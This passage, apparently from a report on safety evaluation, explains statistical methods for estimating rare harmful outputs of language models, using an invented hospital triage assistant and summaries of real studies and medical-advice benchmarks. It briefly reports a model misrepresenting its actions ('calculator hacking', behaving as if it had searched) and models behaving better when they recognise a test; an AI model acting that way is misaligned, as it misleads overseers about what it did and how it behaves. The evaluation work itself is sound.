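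Du and colleagues scored judges and critics on how well their ratings picked out the consequential steps. The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are consequential as the judge flags more steps. Random ratings score about 0.02. Even perfect ratings can't reach 1, because the effects they are checked against are estimated from a limited number of continuations. Du and colleagues estimated this ceiling by comparing one half of the continuations with the other.

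The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling. The next table gives the critics' results on mathematics problems similar to those they had trained on.

| Measure | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| critics' main score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| ceiling for the main score | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| share of the top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
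| ceiling for that share | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

When the final answer was wrong, the critics' few most confident choices scored close to the ceiling. This is encouraging for accident investigators, but many of the consequential steps in wrong answers just stated the final answer, so a critic could score well by flagging those. When the answer was right, the critics missed most of the consequential steps.

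The judges were small compared with the best models of late 2026, and untrained judges did improve with size, but the smallest critic was about as good as the largest. This suggests that much of the information about a step's effect is not in the text. The effect depends on what the model would have written otherwise, which a reader can't see. In the geometry problem, for example, nothing in the wording of the two sentences shows that one would lead to the mistake and the other wouldn't.

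### Where resampling fails

The most obvious limit of resampling is the amount of computation it takes. When Qwen3-1.7B used its thinking mode on competition mathematics, its reasoning typically had about 300 steps. At 50 continuations per step, studying one answer takes 15,000 continuations. If these average half the length of the full text, the model has to write the equivalent of 7,500 complete answers. Du and colleagues left out texts of more than 600 steps for this reason. A hospital could probably do this after a death but not for every message, and Macar and colleagues also consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. A hospital that rents its model also needs a supplier that reveals the full chain of thought and lets customers restart it from the middle.

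Resampling also works only when the answers vary. Macar and colleagues chose the model and the prompts for the résumé study because the decisions varied. If the triage assistant sent a certain patient home every time, every sentence would have an advantage and an importance of zero. This would be a more dangerous fault than a 9% chance of "home", but the engineer could not find its cause by resampling and would have to change the patient's message instead.

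Even when the answers vary, resampling measures the effects of sentences but not what caused the model to write them. The hint and résumé studies found hidden causes because the researchers already knew which hint or name to change. If a patient's spelling made "This sounds like a pulled muscle" more likely, resampling would identify that sentence as important but would not show that spelling was involved.

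Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report, based on reporting by The Information, that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called "recurrent depth". The term usually refers to passing activations through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. Reasoning done this way leaves no sentences to remove, so engineers would have to test it by intervening on the activations.

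## Estimating how often harmful outputs occur

A hospital can estimate how often its triage assistant gives dangerous advice without knowing what causes it. The hospital collects many outputs, counts the harmful ones and uses the count to estimate how common they are among outputs it hasn't seen. The statistical methods are old, but they are harder to apply to language models because a harmful output may be one in a million and a person or program has to recognise it.

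### One input and many inputs

Query risk is the probability that one given input leads to a harmful output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write it as

Q(c) = P(h(x) = 1), where x is an output drawn at random from the model's answers to c

Here c is the input, and h(x) is 1 if a judge considers the output harmful and 0 otherwise. For the man with chest pain, the query risk was 9%, the probability of "home".

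The hospital also needs figures that cover all its patients. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use three. Worst-query risk is the highest query risk among n inputs. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose query risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one harmful output if the model answers each input once:

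aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂)…(1 − Qₙ)

Suppose two assistants each answer 10,000 messages. With the first, every message has a query risk of 0.01%. With the second, one message has a query risk of 63% and the rest have none.

| Measure | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| worst-query risk | 0.01% | 63% |
| share of messages with a risk above 1% | 0 | 0.01% |
| aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

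The two assistants have the same aggregate risk, but an engineer could start repairing the second after finding its one dangerous message, while the first has no message that stands out.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the hospital draws 1,000 messages at random from those it expects to receive, lets the assistant answer each once, and finds no harmful output. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

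p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%

The test therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of harmful outputs, at 95% confidence. When no sample is harmful, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. Even though the test found no harmful outputs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and at that rate a hospital that gets 100,000 messages a year would give patients harmful advice about 300 times.

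The same formula gives the number of samples needed to find a rare event. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, 1,000 samples have only a 9.5% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the hospital needs about 30,000.

If one output in a million is harmful and the hospital uses the model a million times a day, it should expect one harmful output a day on average, but only about 63% of days would have at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the expected number of harmful outputs as if it were the probability of at least one, and so put that probability at 1. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million sampled outputs with none harmful.

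### Fifty answers to each of 400 prompts

A tester might collect many answers with less work by writing 400 prompts and sampling 50 answers to each, but the 50 answers to one prompt all depend on the same query risk. If all 20,000 answers are harmless, dividing 3 by 20,000 therefore gives an upper bound that is far too low, at 0.015%.

In the worst case, the assistant sends one kind of patient home every time and makes no other mistakes. If one message in 400 comes from such a patient, the overall rate of harm is 0.25%. The chance that 400 random prompts include no such message is (399/400)⁴⁰⁰, or 37%, and sampling each prompt 50 times doesn't change it. With 20,000 different messages, the chance of missing the problem would be practically zero. Without knowing how the risk varies between messages, the tester can count only the 400 prompts, which gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on the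 overall rate of harm.

Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians estimate the number of independent samples that would be equally informative about the overall rate:

effective samples = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the total number of samples, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. With N at 20,000 and m at 50, the effective sample size is 20,000 if ρ is 0, about 3,400 if ρ is 0.1, and 400 if ρ is 1. To estimate the overall rate, a tester should therefore use more prompts and fewer samples per prompt. Repeated answers to one prompt are useful for estimating that prompt's query risk.

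### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and used no tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they took the answer from greedy decoding, then sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored every answer.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
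|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five requests and 74.0% is about 232. A request counts in the second column even if 9,999 of its answers were refusals, so the 74.0% doesn't mean that the model usually complied. A test with one answer per request would class most of these requests as safe, even though they have a small query risk. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

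These are deliberate attempts at misuse, and a patient with chest pain isn't trying to get bad advice, but the statistics are the same.

### Importance sampling

Collecting ten thousand answers to every message is impractical for most testers. Importance sampling reduces the number needed by drawing answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correcting the estimated rate for the alteration.

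If p(x) is the original model's probability of output x and q(x) is the altered model's, then

Q = Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · h(x)

The second sum is an average over outputs drawn from the altered model, with each harmful output weighted by p(x)/q(x). This works only if the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can.

Suppose the hospital has improved its assistant, so that "home" now has a probability of 0.1% for the man with chest pain.

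| Answer | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| emergency | 0.899 | 0.5 | 1.798 |
| clinic | 0.100 | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| home | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.005 |

In 1,000 samples from the altered model, about 200 will be "home". Each counts as 0.005, so the estimate is 200 × 0.005 / 1,000 = 0.001, the true probability. In 1,000 samples from the original model, the tester would expect one "home" and have a 37% chance of seeing none. The standard error is about 100% of the true value with ordinary sampling and 6% with importance sampling. Ordinary sampling would need about 250 times as many samples to be as precise.

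The saving is smaller with real text, because harmful answers have many wordings with different weights. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They got similar savings on everyday questions that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and the advantage was greatest when such answers were rare.

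The method can fail without warning. Suppose the original model has two harmful answers, "home" at 0.08% and "take an antacid" at 0.02%, and the altered model gives the second only once in 100,000 samples. The second answer then has a weight of 20. In 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, that answer never appears, and the estimate is about 0.08%. In the other 1% it appears, usually once, and the estimate jumps to about 2.1%. The average over all tests is the correct 0.1%, but a hospital that runs the test once will probably get a figure that is too low.

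Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only on requests for which ordinary sampling also found harmful answers, and they left out the rest. Even the figures from ordinary sampling are rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

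Building the altered model requires access to the original's parameters, so a hospital that rents its model would have to rely on the supplier to build it. Angell and colleagues also tested only single questions, on models that don't write out their reasoning before answering. They give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but report no results for them.

### The same request in other words

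A precise estimate for one message may not apply when another patient describes the same symptoms in different words. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the query risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewrite.

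This comparison tends to exaggerate the difference because it sets the original against the highest of 25 estimates. However, ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites mattered. Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 of the original requests and their riskiest rewrites 100 times each, and it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewrites.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) makes a similar point about requests written in five forms, including Chinese and mixed-language text. A triage assistant tested only on tidy English sentences could pose a much higher risk to patients who write in other ways.

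The remedy is to sample messages as well as answers. If F(τ) is the share of messages whose query risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new messages exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one message in 1,000 has a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that the next 1,000 patients include at least one with such a message. Angell and colleagues tested this formula by estimating F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites and predicting the worst risks in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the rewrites at random, so most requests presumably had versions in both parts. Predicting the risk of new requests would be a harder test.

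### From a small test to a large deployment

The formula cannot predict risks higher than the highest in the test. If no tested message has a risk above 1%, the estimated share of messages above 1% is zero, whether the hospital expects a thousand patients or a million. Jones and colleagues try to address this by extrapolating from the highest risks observed.

They rank the tested inputs by query risk and look at how the top of the ranking grows with the number of inputs. Let Q(n) be the risk that one input in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

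−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a + b · ln n

The method fits the line to the ten highest risks in the test and extends it to the number of inputs expected in use. This assumes that the top of the distribution of −ln(−ln Q) behaves like that of a Gumbel distribution, the same family as the noise in Gumbel-max sampling. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values.

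A simplified version needs only two points. Suppose one message in 100 has a risk above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a risk above 0.1%. These risks are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the size of the exponent falls by a quarter. The formula implies that it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of messages.

| Messages | Risk that about one message exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
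| 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to the few highest observations. If the second test figure had been 0.2%, the forecast for a million messages would have been 15%.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the risks instead of the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

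Some forecasts were off by much more than a factor of ten, which is already a large error for a hospital. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but this was mostly on risks so small that the absolute errors were below two percentage points.

Most of these tests also replaced query risk with the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a model can compute without sampling. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the highest risk would exceed 50%. This is better evidence, but the test covered only 10,000 requests.

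The experiments checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and always with the same kind of requests in testing and deployment. A hospital that tested 1,000 messages could therefore forecast for about a million, provided the new patients wrote about the same things in the same ways. The experiments don't show how wrong the forecast would be if a flu epidemic or a new group of patients changed the messages.

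### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can get realistic inputs by reusing past conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next response. OpenAI could then compare the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

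The first test was whether the method could predict if a problem would become more or less common. For banned content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13. Difficult prompts help find failures, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter those failures.

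For GPT-5.4, however, the predicted rates were no more accurate overall than the previous model's rates. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the live service, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

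Using real conversations can also make a test harder for a model to recognise. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

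A hospital could replay past messages that its nurse line received, with names and other identifying details removed. Outsiders without such records can use public collections of conversations but should expect larger errors. With one collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

### When only the input is random

Greedy decoding removes the sampler's randomness, but some rare input may still lead to a harmful output every time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) studies how probable such inputs are, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

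The method splits a very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Suppose the model ranks a token first for one input in a million. The program starts with activations typical of the inputs and keeps the 10% that come closest to producing the token. It copies these, varies the copies slightly while keeping them plausible, and again selects the closest 10%. If the token ranks first after six rounds of selection, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

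One study compared several methods of estimating the probability that a network will produce a particular token, using networks with one, two or four layers. Methods that searched through possible input texts often found none that produced the token, so they estimated its probability as zero. An older method that recombines parts of activations tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

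The new method usually performed better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, but the older one performed better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A hospital would probably prefer an overestimate to an underestimate, although an overestimate might lead it to reject a safe assistant.

These experiments differ greatly from the use of a triage assistant, since the inputs were random strings of tokens and each event was a single next token. The program may also find activations that no actual text produces. Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates are not certified bounds. Their reference figures used more than four billion random inputs, but an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times among them.

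### When the judge is wrong

All these methods need a judge to decide which outputs are harmful. People can't read millions of answers, so testers usually use another language model. When harm is rare, even a very accurate judge can give a misleading count.

Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful. The judge catches every harmful output and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million outputs:

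| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all outputs | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| flagged by the judge | 100 | about 1,000 | about 1,100 |

The judge is wrong on only one output in 1,000, but it flags 0.11% of outputs as harmful, eleven times the true rate of 0.01%. About nine in ten flagged outputs are therefore harmless.

Repeated sampling increases the effect of a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests will have at least one flagged answer in 10,000 samples, even if the model never does anything harmful. Some of the 74.0% that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B could therefore be false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were the same for every model, false alarms could affect at most 17.9% of requests, the total reported for Olmo-3-7B, but judges are not equally accurate on every model's writing.

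*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. It covers only outputs that the StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used, had already flagged. People rated many of these outputs harmless, and four other judges did little better than chance at telling the harmful ones from the rest. In the setting closest to Angell and colleagues', direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B, one judge was right only 45% of the time. These are hard cases, so the judges would do better on ordinary outputs. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because nearly all of them sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

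Judges can also miss harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with the majority view of human raters on 596 outputs.

| Judge | Share of flagged outputs that were harmful | Share of harmful outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% |

A hospital using the last judge would underestimate the number of harmful outputs by a factor of about fifteen. The direction of the error isn't predictable either. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with people on 93% of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 mistakes were harmful responses it judged safe. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), where about half of the checked cases came from a medical practice, the judge more often mistook safe responses for harmful ones.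 In one condition, it correctly flagged 79 harmful responses and missed 4, but also flagged 35 of 772 safe ones.

That is a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, or 45 times the rate in the worked example. If the same rate applied to a triage assistant whose true rate of harm was one in 10,000, only about one flagged answer in 450 would be harmful. A judge's accuracy may also depend on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Dangerous triage advice seems closer to the first kind, since "rest at home" is harmless in most conversations.

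### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. In terms of harm, it is

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Here f is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags, and s is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. In the worked example, this gives (0.0011 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001), or about 0.01%, which is correct.

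Measuring f precisely enough is difficult. The correction subtracts 0.1% from 0.11%, so a small error in f has a large effect on the result. To know f to within 0.005 percentage points, which is half the true rate of harm, people would have to check about 1.5 million harmless outputs, and the judge would then save them no work.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, include this uncertainty in a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. With an imperfect judge, the limit on the flagged rate becomes

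f + (s − f) · α

The limit on the share of answers flagged is then lowered to allow for chance and for errors in the judge's estimated detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a hospital wants to show that harm occurs in less than 0.1% of answers. People have checked 100 harmful outputs, of which the judge caught 90, and 1,000 harmless ones, of which it flagged 1. The formula gives a limit of 0.19%. If the judge reads 100,000 new answers, allowing for uncertainty lowers the limit to about 0.02%. A harmless assistant would still have about 0.1% of its answers flagged, so it would fail. People would have to check about 3,600 harmless outputs before such an assistant had an even chance of passing.

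It is stricter than necessary for rare harms, but it errs on the safe side, which is what a hospital should want. Feng and colleagues' main example uses a limit of 25%, where a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would hardly matter.

For rare harms, having people check the flagged outputs takes much less work. If they read a random 300 of the 1,100 and find 27 harmful, the estimated rate is 0.11% × 9%, or about 0.01%, and the 95% margin of error is about a third of that. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects its success rates in a similar way. Checking flagged outputs removes the false alarms but not the misses, so people also need to read some of the unflagged outputs. If only one in 10,000 of those or fewer is a miss, they would have to read a great many to find any.

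### Harms that nobody listed

A judge counts only the kinds of harm that its instructions describe. If the hospital's judge looks for patients wrongly kept at home, it won't count cases where the assistant sends people to a closed clinic or frightens healthy patients into going to the emergency department. These other harms could still be common even if the rate of the listed harms is zero.

Calculator hacking was a problem of this sort, since it first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later searched replayed conversations more broadly for unfamiliar behaviour, and this search would have found the problem before release. The result is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

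For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real responses found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The search had a 95% chance of catching every new kind with a rate above about 0.003%, assuming that it would notice anything that occurred at least ten times and that there were no more than ten new kinds. At that rate, a behaviour would occur about 20 times on average, so chance variation would rarely bring the count below ten.

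A rate of 0.003% is three cases in 100,000 answers, so a new fault could injure several patients a year at a large hospital and still be too rare for this search to find. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. If the new model can do things the old one couldn't, such as book appointments or change prescriptions, the old conversations may contain no message that would trigger the failure, however many the hospital replays.

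## Medical advice as a test case

The triage assistant is invented, but researchers have run similar tests on real models. They have counted dangerous answers, asked the same questions repeatedly, reworded questions, and checked whether explanations help people notice bad advice.

### Harm by omission

The benchmark in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) is based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. Its latest version has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, plus 1,000 variants of them. For each case, the researchers listed plausible actions, such as ordering a blood test or sending the patient to an emergency department. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means a good answer should include the action, and a rating of 3 or less means a good answer should leave it out.

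An answer can therefore do harm by recommending a bad action or by omitting a necessary one. The physicians also graded the possible harm using the World Health Organization's categories, which class harm as severe if the patient needs a life-saving or other major intervention, dies sooner or suffers major lasting damage. An error counted as severe only if all the raters agreed.

The researchers tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

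These figures measure potential harm, because they assume someone follows the advice exactly and does nothing else. Most of the cases were puzzling rather than urgent, so they don't test emergency triage. In the first version of the paper, a baseline that recommended no action did worse than every model.

*IatroBench* (2026) reports the same imbalance. All six models tested had higher average scores for harm by omission (0.79 to 2.28) than for harm by bad recommendations (at most 0.61). Anthropic's Opus was the judge and also got the lowest omission score, so the ranking of the models is somewhat suspect. The imbalance is more believable because it appears in every model.

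Omissions are hard to explain with methods that trace a token through the network. If the assistant writes a sensible paragraph about muscle strain but leaves out a needed sentence telling the man to go to hospital, there is no token to trace. An engineer would have to write the missing sentence and investigate why the model gave it a low probability.

The first version of NOHARM ran each model ten times with two prompts and reported averages. The latest version varies the cases and the prompts but doesn't report how many times it repeated identical runs. Its rates therefore can't distinguish a model that fails on the same tenth of patients every time from one that fails on every patient a tenth of the time.

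### The same patient, asked again

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three models 150 questions about breathing problems in July 2026, putting each question twice, in separate conversations about ten days apart. Physicians who did not know which model had written each answer judged whether it was acceptable, and then whether the two answers to each question would lead the patient to act differently.

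| Model | Advice changed | Acceptable, first round | Acceptable, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 6.0% | 88.0% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.7% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 15.3% | 74.0% | 72.0% |

Some changes were large. For two, five and eight of the 150 questions respectively, the urgency moved by at least two levels on a five-level scale or switched between emergency care and home or routine care.

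The averages show almost none of this. Grok's acceptable answers fell only from 111 to 108, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.59. With these totals, that implies about 24 questions moved between acceptable and unacceptable. Roughly 13 answers got worse and 11 got better, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average, but a patient who gets a worse answer isn't helped by a better answer to someone else's question.

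Xiao and colleagues used the public websites, so they could not fix the temperature or rule out that a company had changed its model between rounds. Their figures therefore combine every source of variation in the answers over ten days, and patients who use these websites are exposed to the same variation.

Two answers are too few to estimate how often the advice for one patient varies. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 descriptions that real people had posted online, giving each model every description ten times at temperature 1. The models chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

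The reasoning model o4-mini-high answered 20 of the 45 cases correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others. The much older gpt-3.5-turbo did this on only five cases, but it got 22 cases wrong every time, compared with four for o4-mini-high. Some of the newer model's inconsistency is therefore progress, because it is sometimes right on cases that the older model always got wrong. One model, gpt-4.5-preview, never alternated between right and wrong answers on the same case.

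Kopka and colleagues also combined the ten answers. Taking the least urgent one raised accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points, because most errors were too cautious, while taking the most urgent one lowered it by 6. This evidence does not justify a hospital's choosing the least-urgent rule, because accuracy counts an unnecessary visit and a missed heart attack as equal errors, and only two of the 45 cases were emergencies. GPT-5 misjudged one of those two in two of ten runs without reasoning and in three of ten with it, so the least-urgent rule would give that patient the wrong advice in both settings.

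Models can vary in their medical advice without making an error, since doctors themselves disagree on some decisions. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (Landon, Savage and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on four such hospital decisions, including when to restart a blood thinner after a bleed. Each model was given each case in five fresh sessions. The recommendations were mixed in 12 of the 24 combinations of model and case, and some split three to two. Five sessions would also often miss a less common answer. It seems worse than the variation that no output described the case as a close call. A doctor who asked once would have seen a confident answer, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite one.

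Other systems are more consistent. *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* reports that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 recommended the same treatment in all ten runs for the same patient, although the models still invented facts. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a system that selects a written triage guideline and executes it, much like Landgrebe's proposal to let explicit rules make the final decision. The system was right in all ten runs on 47 of 50 scenarios, compared with 43 when the model read the same guideline and judged the case as a whole. A version that searched the web instead of using the guideline changed its answer on 13 scenarios.

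Disagreement between runs can also serve as a warning. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a system that runs each case five times and passes it to a doctor unless the answers are similar enough. With a strict threshold, the system handled about half of the cases itself and got 98.9% of them right. In the three remaining errors, the model gave consistent but wrong answers, and no number of repeats is certain to reveal errors of this kind.

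### What temperature and wording change

Lowering the temperature makes medical answers more repeatable, though how much depends on the model. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, two models predicted the results of a depression questionnaire for 2,258 students, ten times each at temperature 0.1. The GPT model's prediction changed between runs for 23.6% of students, and the Gemini model's for 1.5%. Yet the two models' most common predictions had similar F1 scores (which combine misses and false alarms), at 0.734 and 0.739. In a sample of 400 students with five repeats, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0 reduced the share of students whose GPT prediction changed only from 16.5% to 15.5%, a difference of four students.

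Temperature has a larger effect on agents that write orders into a patient's record. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 tasks five times each on two small models. They counted how often the orders differed between runs, excluding tasks in which the model placed no order.

| Model and temperature | Tasks with different orders | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
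| Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | 3 of 20 | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | 10 of 20 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | 11 of 21 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 | 43 of 43 | 18% |

At the higher temperature, Llama's code, recorded value, drug or dose differed between runs in 28 of the 43 tasks. In 26, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. The benchmark marks each run only as a pass or a fail, and Llama failed every run in 22 of the 43 tasks. These weak models mostly failed in ways that varied between runs. No model passed every run of a task while changing the medical content of its order, so the experiment doesn't show that a capable model's orders would vary while still passing.

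Making a model's medical advice more consistent does not necessarily make it safer. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested gpt-4o-mini on urgent symptoms such as a sudden severe headache. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the average share of runs that gave the most common answer from about 45% to more than 90%. At both temperatures, at least 99.7% of the answers were not urgent enough. This failure rate is weak evidence of what the model knows about medicine, because the prompts told it to act as a layperson and it may have been predicting what an ordinary person would do.

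Differences in wording are a poor measure of differences in advice. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, found that at temperature 0 Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only 33 different texts in 120 attempts, while GPT-4.1 kept changing its wording but not its meaning. A hospital that judged reliability by counting distinct texts would therefore rate GPT-4.1 as the less reliable model.

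Patients also vary their wording, which can change the advice even when the illness is the same. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers OpenAI's consumer health service, launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and presented each under 16 conditions, which gave 960 answers. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in some cases of impending respiratory failure it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

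One condition added relatives or friends who played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a shift in the advice by 11.7, mostly towards less urgent care. The confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain. Each combination had only about one answer, so a change in any single case could be due to sampling, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall shift.

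Clinicians are a fair comparison because they also respond to how a patient writes. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that, when the medical content was the same, changes in gender and language style altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found a similar difference for tone and gender.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

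A doctor who reads a model's explanation might notice when its advice is dangerous. Early experiments often could not test this because they used only correct advice. In 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reported that marks on the image helped doctors who were not specialists. In 2024, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also found a benefit, again using only correct advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, from 2023, found that explanations did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI. It cites an earlier study in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations about psychiatric drugs.

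In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 images with help from an AI, which came with different kinds of explanation. Written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much. Text combined with a map of the important parts of the image worked best, but explanations did harm when the AI's answer was correct but its reasons were wrong.

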